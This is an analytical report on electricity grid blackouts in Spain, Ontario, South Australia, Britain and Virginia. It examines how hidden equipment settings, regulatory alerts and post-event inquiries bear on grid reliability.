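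That is 24 changes in ten minutes, or one every 25 seconds. A control room that runs contingency analysis every five minutes would make about 12 changes between one result and the next, and one that runs it every 15 minutes might finish the whole sequence before the software had checked any of it. Even if each change was sensible by itself, the untested combination could leave the grid one failure away from trouble without the operators knowing.

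This is a convincing account of how live oversight can fail while operators are working hard, but it is less certain that this happened in Madrid. EPRI acknowledges that public reports do not show which tools Red Eléctrica had or what results those tools gave, and it completed its review without the panel's final report. The review's sponsors also had an interest in the outcome. Iberdrola and Endesa own power stations of the kind that Red Eléctrica blames, and they supplied much of the data, including recordings of telephone calls. In those calls, Red Eléctrica's operators mention a shortage of voltage-controlling generation in the south and describe the market's cost ranking as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear whether they thought they had the authority to override it.

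If the operators did have doubts, those doubts matter as much as the software. Operators who have to justify the cost of starting a plant may wait until they are sure they need it, and the plant that Spain's operators chose at 12:22 needed 90 minutes to start. If they had ordered it at 11:00, after the first large voltage swings, it would have been running in time.

### Red Eléctrica's account

Red Eléctrica disputes that it ran the grid with too little margin. In its view, voltages were normal at noon, it followed the agreed procedures and the damping measures worked. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames generators that failed to absorb reactive power and plants that disconnected when they should have stayed connected. It adds that the company's reactors worked correctly but were never a substitute for generators that adjust continuously.

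Red Eléctrica also rejects the idea that a 435-kilovolt limit allows plants to disconnect at 435. The limit is the highest voltage allowed in operation, and a relay needs a higher threshold plus a delay. A Spanish ministerial order of 2020 requires generators to withstand 440 kilovolts for at least an hour and up to 480 briefly. Red Eléctrica has a good case here. If every plant covered by that order had complied, there would have been far more room above 435 than the limit alone suggests. But older plants had weaker obligations, and if the limit is safe only when plants' relays are set correctly, somebody has to check them.

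Red Eléctrica overstates its main defence, which is that the grid suffered far more than the N-1 criterion requires it to survive. The company lists the day's failures in sequence and numbers them up to N-12, but the failures were not independent. The Granada trip removed 355 megawatts, about a third of what a large nuclear unit produces, and planners routinely study losses as large as the whole unit. The later trips followed because voltage rose after the earlier ones. The N-1 criterion is supposed to prevent cascades, so the length of this one is poor evidence that the first event was beyond the standard.

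The official calculations had nevertheless shown that the grid was secure. The most likely explanation is that they tested the wrong conditions. Red Eléctrica says it planned voltage control each day on the assumption that all generators would comply with the rules. A simulation that gives every generator its full reactive response and a correct relay setting will show a safe grid whether or not the real generators match those assumptions.

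Other Spanish studies were more critical of Red Eléctrica. The government's June 2025 report found too little capacity to control voltage, failures in planning, and plants that disconnected too early, according to *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025). The utilities' association, aelēc, commissioned a study that blamed Red Eléctrica's management and a lack of reserve for voltage control, according to *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (Strategic Energy, 2025). Both aelēc's members and Red Eléctrica may face claims for damages, so neither is neutral.

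When the panel's final report appeared, Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that the report showed no cause attributable to the company, and noted that it did not list generation scheduling among the causes. The panel did not assign liability to anyone, so the lack of blame in its report does not clear anyone. Its diagram of causes includes the manual switching of reactors on Red Eléctrica's grid, which followed the company's practice. Manuel Alcázar Ortega of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026), divides responsibility more fairly. He says some conventional generators did not control voltage as required, renewable plants were not controlling it at all, and the operator ran out of time to use its manual equipment.

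### Automatic reactors and tighter limits

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. It wants grid companies to switch reactors automatically, and Spain to apply the European voltage range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. It also wants grid companies to check that generators' relay settings match the rules and to investigate every unexpected trip in ordinary operation, to find bad settings before they contribute to a blackout. The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor, and that control rooms see their remaining reactive reserves in real time.

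All of this can be done with existing technology. EPRI reports that the French operator, RTE, has automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this type. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

Automatic reactors need careful settings. During the first Spanish oscillation, voltage rose and fell every 1.6 seconds. A scheme with no delay could have switched reactors in and out with each swing and made matters worse. With a ten-second delay, it would have ignored the swings and still acted within the final minute, if its threshold was low enough. A threshold of 430 kilovolts would have triggered it too late for Granada, where the main grid was below 418. An automatic scheme would therefore also need to respond to how fast voltage is rising, or to measurements on the smaller networks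 where the plants connect.

Tighter limits cost money because holding voltage below 420 kilovolts on a sunny day with low demand means buying more equipment or paying conventional plants to run when the market doesn't need them. After the blackout, Red Eléctrica first kept more gas-fired plants running to control voltage, and customers paid for them. In June 2025 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, approved rules that let renewable plants control voltage in response to grid conditions. That October, Red Eléctrica told the regulator that rapid voltage changes had returned, and the CNMC approved temporary changes to the operating rules.

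ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's proposed solutions as ready to deploy. Adopting them is voluntary, and the panel has no role in checking whether anyone does. Spain's regulator and grid companies must decide how soon to automate the reactors and whether to give up the 435-kilovolt limit.

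## What happens when operators do not know how connected equipment is set?

Grid companies use computer models to study possible failures, but other companies own much of the equipment they model. If a model leaves out a setting, a grid can appear safe in a study when it is close to failing, as happened with Spain's wrongly set generators. Operators then have no reason to load the grid less heavily or to ask the owner for a different setting.

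In an early case, the operators and the equipment belonged to the same company. On 9 November 1965, a backup relay in Ontario tripped one of five lines carrying power from the Niagara hydroelectric plants towards Toronto, although the line had no fault. Ontario Hydro had set the relay in 1963 to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the line could carry, and the flow had since grown to that level. The Federal Power Commission, which investigated for the US government, found that the company's operators did not know the setting. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, and about 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost power.

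Ontario Hydro could have prevented this by checking its own files. When a customer or an independent generator owns the equipment, the grid company may not know that a setting exists.

### South Australia, 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged high-voltage lines north of Adelaide and caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Wind farms in the area rode through the first dips as they were supposed to, but most of their turbines had a counter that cut output after a preset number of dips within two minutes. Nine wind farms reduced their output by a total of 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds, and the counters caused the reduction at eight of them.

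The lost generation equalled a quarter of South Australia's demand. Replacement power from neighbouring Victoria overloaded the link between the two states, which tripped less than a second later. The frequency in South Australia then fell at about 6 hertz per second, too fast for automatic load shedding to work, and the whole state lost power.

The turbine manufacturers and wind farm owners had chosen the limits. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, did not know about them because the models that owners had supplied did not include the counter. AEMO concluded in its final report (2017) that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating. The owners raised the limits soon after the blackout, which suggests the original limits were stricter than the turbines needed.

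The Australian Energy Regulator took four owners to court for using ride-through settings that AEMO and the local grid company had not approved. Between 2020 and 2022, the Federal Court ordered AGL to pay A$3.5 million, Pacific Hydro A$1.1 million, Snowtown Wind Farm Stage 2 A$1 million and the owner of the Hornsdale wind farm A$550,000. The owners could have had the settings approved at any time before the storm.

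### Great Britain, 2019

Lightning struck a line north of London at 16:52 on 9 August 2019, and relays cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. The Hornsea offshore wind farm then lost 737 megawatts of output because its controls responded badly to the voltage dip, and a steam turbine producing 244 megawatts tripped at the Little Barford gas plant. The system operator, National Grid ESO, was holding about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, which could just have covered the combined loss of 981 megawatts.

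It could not also cover the small generators on local networks. ESO estimated that about 150 megawatts of this generation tripped because the fault shifted the timing of the voltage wave, and another 350 megawatts because the frequency was falling too quickly. Small generators use these signals to detect that their part of the network has been cut off from the main grid. A generator that keeps feeding an isolated section can endanger repair crews and can be damaged when the section is reconnected.

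Many of the relays tripped when the frequency changed by 0.125 hertz per second, a setting that came from the industry's own connection rules. The formula in the earlier worked example shows how sensitive that is. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, losing 2% of the grid's power makes the frequency fall at exactly this rate:

50 × 0.02 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.125 Hz per second

With half the inertia, losing 1% is enough. A relay meant to detect that a village had been cut off from the grid could therefore trip because a power station had failed at the other end of the country.

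ESO knew about this danger and tried to keep the frequency from changing that fast. It did not know how much generation would trip if the attempt failed, because nobody had a reliable record of the settings at thousands of small sites. The first fall in frequency stopped at about 49.1 hertz. About a minute after the lightning strike, a gas turbine at Little Barford also tripped, and the loss of its 210 megawatts took the frequency below 49 hertz. More small generators then tripped, although they should have stayed connected. At 48.8 hertz, automatic load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers.

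Power was back within 45 minutes, but the railways took much longer to recover. About 60 trains built by Siemens had shut down automatically when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, although their specification called for them to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 hertz. Drivers could restart about half of them, but the rest had newer software and needed a technician. ESO had no reason to expect this, since it does not normally study how trains respond to frequency.

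The energy regulator, Ofgem, reported in January 2020 that ESO had relied too heavily on owners' own evidence that their power stations met the rules, and that ESO should have done more to understand the small generators. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund for consumers.

An industry programme to change the small generators' settings began later in 2019. It raised the threshold from 0.125 to 1 hertz per second, with a half-second delay, and removed the protection based on the timing of the voltage wave. Owners had until 2022 to comply, and network companies offered them payments towards the cost. By the same formula, a grid with H = 4 would have to lose 16% of its power to reach the new threshold. However, the new settings also make the relays slower to detect a section that really has become isolated.

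### Data centres that leave together

Large customers can cause the opposite problem by disconnecting when the grid has enough generation. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that relays cleared every fault correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts still left the grid, although the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them.

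The cause was again a counter. When voltage dips, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries, and it normally switches them back once the voltage recovers. But many sites had a scheme that counted the dips and moved the whole site to backup generators after a set number, typically three within a minute. The site then stayed on the generators until someone reconnected it by hand.

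Meanwhile, the utility's equipment was attempting to restore the line. Breakers often close again automatically after a fault because most faults on overhead lines are brief. This fault had not cleared, so each attempt caused another dip.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

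About 1,260 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. The owners could have prevented this by setting their counters to five, so that none reached its limit. The utility could also have prevented it by allowing only one attempt to reconnect the line, since the data centres would then have experienced two dips and returned to the grid. The owners had chosen their settings without considering the utility's reconnection sequence, and the grid's operators did not expect the loss.

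That evening the frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. A much larger event followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when another 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia. Relays cleared the fault properly. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, 2,970 megawatts of data centre load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%.

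The second wave of disconnections is more worrying because the first caused it. No further wave followed, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes by reducing generation. But operators could do nothing between the waves, and nobody had established in advance how many data centres would disconnect at a given voltage.

Similar losses have occurred elsewhere. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2026) mentions 26 incidents in Texas in which load was lost after correctly cleared faults. Utility Dive reports that Ireland's grid operators recorded four large losses of data centre demand, with the size of the losses growing from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 megawatts in May 2025.

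A single disturbance can also disconnect customers and generators at the same time. After repeated faults near Odessa, Texas, on 4 July 2026, the grid lost about 370 megawatts of load and 214 megawatts of generation, according to preliminary figures in ERCOT's *Recent Ride Through Events* (2026). The two losses partly offset each other, but with different equipment settings the grid might have lost mostly generation or mostly load.

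### What NERC asked for in May 2026

In September 2025, NERC asked grid companies how they were dealing with large loads. Many had no process for agreeing protection requirements with large-load customers, according to ESIG's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). In April 2026, NERC's board noted that planning studies had failed to predict load losses going back to 2022 (NERC, *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting*, 2026).

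On 4 May, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on what it calls computational loads: data centres and cryptocurrency mines. One reason was that the losses happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses", according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert itself, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies:

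| Action | What grid companies should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Models | Collect UPS settings, protective relay settings, and the voltage and timing at which each site reconnects |
| 2. Studies | Find areas where losing these loads could make the grid unstable |
| 3. Changes | Treat a change of settings or a new use of the site as a reason to repeat studies |
| 4. Commissioning | Test each site before normal operation, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal |
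| 5. Protection | Use the site's settings to check its response to ordinary faults, and fix the grid's side of any problem |
| 6. Recorders | Install instruments that capture what each site does during a disturbance |
| 7. Communication | Set up ways to give sites instructions |

NERC is asking for the right information. If Virginia's grid companies had known about the counters in 2024, they could have found the conflict simply by comparing the counters' timing with the sequence for restoring lines.

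The alert is weaker as a way of getting that information. NERC addressed it to grid companies because data centre owners were not on its register and had no duty to answer. Even the grid companies only had to acknowledge the alert and answer the questions that applied to them by 3 August. They could reply that they had no plans to change their requirements, and they faced no penalty for not taking the actions. NERC also asked how much work each action would take, and "cumbersome" was one of the possible answers.

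NERC is now developing binding rules. The first standards had passed their final industry ballot by October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). One draft listed in NERC's *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) covers how protection is coordinated and disturbances are monitored. Requirements to stay connected through a dip are due only in a second phase, expected in 2027.

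The proposed standards apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts, so they could miss many smaller sites that behave alike. Hargrave puts the 2024 loss at 1,151 megawatts, a lower figure than NERC's, spread over about 60 data centres and 25 to 30 substations. That averages about 19 megawatts per data centre and roughly 40 per substation, both below the threshold, although some sites were well above it and newer ones are often much bigger. Britain had the same difficulty with small generators.

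### Sensible settings that add up badly

Each owner had a good reason for its setting.

| Equipment | What the setting protected | What the grid needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup relay in Ontario | Equipment, if another breaker failed to clear a fault | A line that stayed in service at higher flows |
| Wind turbines in South Australia | Machinery and electronics, from the strain of repeated dips | Power during a storm with several faults |
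| Small generators in Britain | Repair crews and the generator, if the local network became isolated | Power after a large station failed |
| Data centres in Virginia | Computers and cooling, from an unreliable supply | Demand that returned once the fault was over |

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, says data centre owners choose cautious thresholds for switching to batteries because switching costs them almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers can be very expensive. Savalia adds that "no individual setting was wrong". That is true from the owner's side, since disconnecting one 19-megawatt site barely affects the grid and spares the owner a small risk at almost no cost.

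The harm comes from many sites doing the same thing at once. Data centre companies copy designs from one campus to the next, so their equipment tends to have similar thresholds. Engineers avoid this in automatic load shedding by disconnecting customers in steps.

Owners could stagger their settings in a similar way. If the data centres that disconnected at the third dip in 2024 had been divided equally among limits of three, four, five and six dips a minute, half the load, about 630 megawatts, would have disconnected, in two steps more than five seconds apart. But no owner would volunteer for the most sensitive setting or know which settings its competitors had chosen, so someone with information about the whole region would have to assign them.

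The grid company can also contribute to the problem. It decides how many times breakers try to restore a line, and a customer cannot adapt its counter to a sequence it does not know. Savalia wants utilities to publish the sequence for lines that feed data centres. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC similarly advises utilities to consider sensitive loads when setting up automatic reconnection. Cutting the number of attempts is probably cheaper than rebuilding a data centre's power supply, but some lines would then stay out of service after faults that would have cleared by themselves.

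### How much would the remedies catch?

A register of settings is the obvious first step, and none of the other remedies works well without it. It has to include logic as well as thresholds. A form that recorded only the lowest voltage a wind farm or data centre could tolerate would have missed the counters in South Australia and Virginia. The register also has to stay current, because a software update can change how equipment responds, as happened with the British trains.

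Owners may be slow to supply their settings, since doing so takes work and can reveal a problem they will have to fix. Owners in Texas have a reason to cooperate. According to Savalia, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, tells planners who are unsure about a site to assume that it will disconnect and stay disconnected if voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. An owner who can show that its site performs better than this gets a more favourable model.

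That assumption would have been useful in Virginia. The 2024 dips cut voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for at least 42 milliseconds, so a study would have shown every affected data centre disconnecting at the first dip. It would have predicted the loss too early, but correctly shown that it would be very large. A pessimistic assumption is safer here than assuming that customers stay connected, though it may lead planners to refuse or delay sites that would have caused no trouble.

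Tests can reveal settings that an owner has forgotten to report, but only if they resemble the event that triggers the setting. NERC's suggested 10% change in voltage would show whether a site is extremely sensitive. It would probably not set off a counter that responds to deep dips, and a single change cannot do so because the counter needs several. A better test would replay a recorded sequence, such as the six dips of July 2024, into the site's controls, though it would cover only the kinds of events that have already happened.

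Ride-through rules deal with this behaviour directly. Since 2018, Australia's most demanding standard for new generators has required them to stay connected through up to 15 voltage disturbances in five minutes. The disturbances in the 2016 storm and in Virginia were well within that limit. A rule that covers only one dip at a time would still allow counters that disconnect equipment after several dips.

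Grid companies are acting before NERC's second phase. On 16 November 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computational loads of 50 megawatts or more. Existing sites would have a year to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. According to Webb's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026), Texas adopted its own rules in July, but they cover only sites approved to connect on or after 15 November 2025. Older sites can therefore go on disconnecting as before.

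Penalties are a less precise tool. Texas can order a site to disconnect if it trips during a disturbance, which is a far stronger threat to a data centre than a fine like those Australian courts imposed. Disconnection is easier to justify when an owner hid or ignored a setting than when equipment failed unexpectedly. Owners who expect punishment whenever they report a problem have less reason to look for one.

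### What owners stand to lose

Staying connected during a dip lets the disturbance reach further into a building full of expensive equipment. Some sites need a change of settings, while others need new software from a manufacturer or a redesign that takes years. Savalia accepts that some existing equipment will never be able to ride through a dip.

The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency miners, told Webb that its members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt they use to comply with the rules, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100-megawatt site. The council opposes the rules, so its figures may be at the high end. They are also a poor guide to data centres' costs. Mines typically have no UPS or backup generators, according to PJM's slides, and may have to buy equipment that a data centre already owns. Some warnings about the danger also come from interested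 parties. Webb quotes an executive who says that losing 2.6 gigawatts at once could black out West Texas, and whose company sells backup power that rides through disturbances.

Owners also dispute who has the right to set the rules. Data centres and other large users have argued that Texas's regulators have no authority over retail customers, and an industrial group warned that it would sue if similar requirements reached its members. The group is reasonably concerned that a grid operator does not know how much disturbance a chip factory can tolerate, but the factory's owner is no better informed about how much sudden loss the grid can withstand. The people who would suffer a blackout have no say in what either decides.

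Regulators faced this conflict earlier with wind and solar farms, and offered exemptions. FERC (2025) approved ride-through standards that excuse existing plants whose hardware cannot comply, if the owner supplies evidence. It also ordered NERC to report later on how the exemptions affect reliability. Exemptions are fair to owners who bought equipment under older rules, as long as operators know which sites are exempt and plan for them to disconnect. Operators can treat the combined loss as a contingency and keep enough reserve to survive it, though other customers would then pay part of the cost.

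Owners of new sites can choose suitable equipment before they build. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computational loads and forecasts up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. Its executive director of system operations, David Souder, argued after the July event that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system".

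## What does review after the event achieve?

Most of the wrong settings described so far were discovered only after equipment had acted on them. Review is supposed to find such mistakes before they do more damage. Owners check each operation of their protection systems within months, and a serious blackout also leads to a formal inquiry, which can take a year.

### Checking every trip

Under NERC's *PRC-004-6*, when protection opens a breaker on the North American high-voltage grid, the breaker's owner has 120 days to determine whether its own equipment misoperated. According to Texas RE's summary of the rule, the owner then has 60 days from finding the cause of a misoperation to write a corrective action plan, with a list of actions and a timetable, or explain why it will not. A relay that trips wrongly on 1 January may therefore have no plan until the end of June, or later if the cause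 is hard to find, and the repair can take longer.

In an earlier version of the rule, which Texas RE quotes, the owner must also evaluate whether the same correction applies to its other protection systems. This may be the most useful duty, because one wrong trip on a quiet day can lead an engineer to a dozen relays with the same mistake.

Regional bodies collect the results and calculate a misoperation rate, which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as misoperations divided by all protection system operations. In the last quarter of 2025, the western region had 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%, according to WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026). Incorrect settings caused 17 of the misoperations, relay failures caused 11, and "as-left" errors, where a worker finishes a job and leaves the equipment in the wrong state, caused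 10. Just over half of the misoperations therefore came from incorrect settings or as-left errors, which are mistakes people made before the event.

Other regions have somewhat higher rates, and their trends differ. The rate in the upper Midwest fell to nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) shows that the rate in Texas rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025.

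Bernhagen, who manages reliability performance at MRO, credits the region's continuing efforts for the fall. In 2025 his team met individually with the owners responsible for about 80% of the region's misoperations over five years. Focusing on those owners was sensible, but the meetings came too late to affect the 2024 figure. MRO projects a similar rate for 2025, though the meetings may take longer to show results.

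### What the rate leaves out

Small changes in these rates mean little. If the 1,223 western operations were independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.043 × 0.957 ÷ 1,223) = 0.011, or about 1.1 percentage points

The underlying rate could therefore be from about 3.2% to 5.5%. A stormy quarter can also lower the rate without anyone improving a setting, because it gives relays more ordinary faults to clear correctly.

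The rate also counts every misoperation equally. *NERC MISOPS*, an older study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common kind. Six of the 53 western cases were more serious, because protection failed to trip or tripped slowly during a fault, and more distant relays had to clear it. WECC says six is more than usual and plans to look into it, but it still marked the quarter green for misoperations. A low misoperation rate can also coincide with a severe disturbance. In the same quarter, WECC's separate score for the severity of grid events was the highest on its chart, mainly because one disturbance disconnected lines, generation and customers.

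NERC plans a yearly report that would help with this. Ndusorouwa describes it as a close study of events that protection engineers can learn from, with no emphasis on metrics, and says the first edition is targeted for the end of 2026.

This process does not cover all equipment. PRC-004-6 applies to transmission owners, generator owners and some distributors. The counters that disconnected Virginia's data centres belonged to none of these, so no rule required their owners, within 120 days, to explain what had happened.

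### Recording a disturbance

Investigators can only review what instruments have recorded. EPRI says a binding standard should specify what triggers a recording, its resolution and length, and how long owners must keep it. Recorders also need enough memory to capture a long disturbance without overwriting the beginning, and enough range to measure extreme voltages. Their clocks must agree so that investigators can tell which of two trips came first.

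Time resolution matters because infrequent readings can mislead engineers as well as miss detail. The first oscillation in Spain repeated every 1.6 seconds. If a control-room system stored one reading every two seconds, each reading would fall about a quarter of a cycle further along the wave than the last, and a graph of the readings would show an oscillation with a period of nearly eight seconds. An engineer with only that graph might look for the wrong kind of oscillation.

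EPRI wants investigators to have operators' logs, recordings of calls, interviews and training records, because instruments don't record why people acted. Investigators also need the grid models that staff were using at the time, to check whether those models could have predicted the event.

### Who investigates a blackout?

In the European Union, a blackout on the scale of Spain's automatically leads to an inquiry by an expert panel. Under EU law, experts from unaffected grid companies must lead the inquiry, and in this case they came from Austria and Hungary. The panel published a factual report in October 2025, then its findings on causes and its recommendations in March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout.

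According to ENTSO-E's list, 30 of the 49 members came from energy regulators, including ACER, their EU agency. Most of the others came from grid companies. Red Eléctrica had a member, the Spanish regulator CNMC had three, and generating companies had none.

EPRI argues that grid companies involved in a blackout, their associations, regulators and government agencies should not normally be the main or only investigators, because each may have decisions to defend. It offers this as a general principle and does not apply it to the Spanish inquiry, whose panel came almost entirely from such organisations. The principle also suits EPRI's sponsors, which are generating companies.

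The panel's findings give some reassurance that it was not protecting its Spanish members. It criticised both the 435-kilovolt limit, which the CNMC had confirmed, and the manual switching of reactors, which was Red Eléctrica's practice. Outsiders still cannot tell whether it softened any findings, and a few members from generating companies or from another industry's accident investigators would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss. The Spanish experts were still worth including because they knew the grid's rules and records best.

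Publishing the facts before the causes gives investigators time to examine the evidence before they commit to an explanation, but it also gives interested parties a chance to offer their own. On the day the factual report appeared, Red Eléctrica (2025) announced that the report confirmed the company's analysis. It cited more than 40 conventional generating units that were connected around the time of the blackout and were required to control voltage. That number does not show how well the units controlled voltage, and the panel later found that their support had not been effective.

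### The missing Spanish data

The panel had a legal mandate to investigate but still had trouble getting data. ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter to Spain's energy minister a month after the blackout, asked for her help. Spanish distributors and generators were reluctant to share their records and said the law bound them to confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data confidential and use it only for the inquiry.

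The panel had first approached these companies through Red Eléctrica. That is the normal route, but it meant asking generators to hand evidence to a company that was likely to blame them. ENTSO-E's letter offered to take the data directly from its owners or from the Spanish government.

By October, Portugal and France had supplied the data the panel needed, but some Spanish data was still missing, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). The panel did not know what had caused most of the trips in the last wave before the collapse. Without the relay records, it could not tell whether each plant had disconnected at a permitted voltage or broken the rules. In March, it reported that at least ten trips broke the requirements. But in its briefing on the final report, ENTSO-E still declined to guarantee the accuracy of data from so many providers.

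Three days after that report appeared, the minister, Sara Aagesen, urged electricity companies to publish all the data they held, according to Spain in English's *Spain’s energy minister urges power firms to make last year’s blackout information* (2026). Her request conflicts with ENTSO-E's promise of confidentiality. Companies will give investigators more data if it stays private, but then nobody outside the inquiry can check its conclusions.

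### Learning and blame

People may withhold data because they fear liability. The panel can use a relay file to explain a trip, but a court can use the same file to decide who pays for it. EPRI therefore wants investigators to keep the search for causes strictly separate from any decision about fault. It warns that evidence can degrade and positions can harden during arguments over access.

Blame can also end an inquiry too early. If investigators conclude that an engineer entered the wrong threshold, they may never ask why nobody checked it or how many other relays have the same error. EPRI adds that hindsight makes a sequence of events look more predictable than it was, which is unfair to operators who had to act without knowing the outcome.

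People who lost power for 16 hours can reasonably expect to know who was responsible, and some will want compensation. Penalties, like the Australian fines after the 2016 blackout, also give owners a reason to check their settings before a storm. When a report assigns no blame, each company can announce that it has been cleared, as Red Eléctrica did.

The European panel rightly left liability to national authorities, but those authorities can read its report, so the fear of liability remains. A better compromise would treat records and testimony differently. The law could require owners to preserve relay settings and recordings and hand them over at once, even if the data might later count against them, with penalties for refusing. Investigators could then protect what operators tell them in interviews, since frank answers depend on trust. Courts would still have the technical records. EPRI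 supports much of this, including legal powers to compel evidence and penalties for obstructing an inquiry. The change would probably take legislation, because some companies would have to give up evidence against themselves.

### From recommendation to rule

A recommendation prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Three North American cases show how long that can take.

| Problem | Early warning | Binding rule | Result so far |
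|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants fail in extreme cold | Inquiry into the Texas cold spell of 2011 | From 2023 | Far fewer unplanned outages in the storms of winter 2025/26 |
| Solar and wind plants disconnect after faults | NERC report of 2017 on a loss in California | Ride-through standards approved in 2025 | Too early to measure |
| Data centres disconnect after faults | NERC review of January 2025 | Proposed in November 2026 | A larger loss in July 2026 |

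The response to cold-weather failures is the best evidence that review can work. After power plants froze in 2011, FERC and NERC recommended better winter preparation, but most of it remained voluntary. In February 2021 plants froze again on a much larger scale, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. Regulators introduced binding requirements only after this second failure.

Unplanned plant outages fell sharply in the storms of winter 2025/26, according to *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026), an article on a joint review by FERC and NERC. Better preparation and transfers of power between regions helped operators avoid planned blackouts. Texas RE also credits winter preparation for an uneventful January and February in 2025, though it notes that the storms in those months were milder than the ones in 2021 and 2022. Texas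 had also increased its battery capacity from about 950 megawatts in 2020 to about 17,500, so new equipment partly explains why it had no emergency.

The figures for the whole of 2025 strengthen the case for winter preparation. Conventional plants were out of service unexpectedly 9.2% of the time, compared with a usual 7% to 8%, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's *2026 State of Reliability*. Yet the same plants performed better than before in the hardest winter week. A general gain in reliability should have improved performance all year, so it is more likely that owners fixed the particular weakness the inquiries had identified.

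Progress was slower for solar and wind plants. In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write new standards on sharing data, checking models, studying the grid and staying connected during faults. The order cites 12 NERC reports on how such plants behaved during disturbances, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Despite these repeated investigations, the remedy had remained largely voluntary.

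Large losses of data-centre load recurred before review led to a binding standard. NERC published its review six months after the Virginia event of July 2024 and advised utilities to study how much load they might lose. Two more losses exceeded 1,000 megawatts in 2025, and the still larger one of July 2026 came before any standard was in force. The relay loadability rule that followed the 2003 blackout also took more than six years.

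### Europe's unfinished recommendations

European inquiries have had less effect. After Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid in July 2021, the expert panel recommended that regulators, grid companies and the owners of small generators make sure mandatory security requirements were implemented and monitored. The panel also called for regulators and grid companies to follow this up, according to ACER's *Final report power system separation Iberia Continental Europe 24 July 2021*. Less than four years later, many generators in Spain had protection settings that did not meet the requirements, so any follow-up had failed to find or correct enough of them.

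The Iberian panel also amended recommendations from an earlier inquiry into the blackout of 21 June 2024 in Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and parts of Croatia. Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on Balkans blackout in summer 2024* (2025) reported the outcome of that inquiry on 3 March 2025, eight weeks before Spain's blackout. Grid companies could hardly have adopted much in that time. By March 2026 they had had a year, but the amendments do not show whether anyone had acted on the original recommendations. A public list of the measures each company had adopted would show this at little cost.

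The Iberian panel said that responsibility for following up its recommendations rests "exclusively with each recipient" (quoted in The Portugal News, 2026), so each company judges its own progress.

Spain did make one important change quickly. Its procedure for letting renewable plants control voltage was fully in force on 17 March 2026, according to a statement by solar industry groups quoted in PV Tech. The final report came out three days later, so it cannot have caused the change. Red Eléctrica had already been consulting on a new voltage-control service since at least January 2024, according to a source in EPRI's review. The blackout probably did more than the inquiry to get the procedure adopted.

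### How much does a clean record prove?

Even with a perfect review system, people learn most from failures, and serious failures are rare. It is therefore hard to tell whether a scheme works or whether the event that would make it fail has not happened yet.

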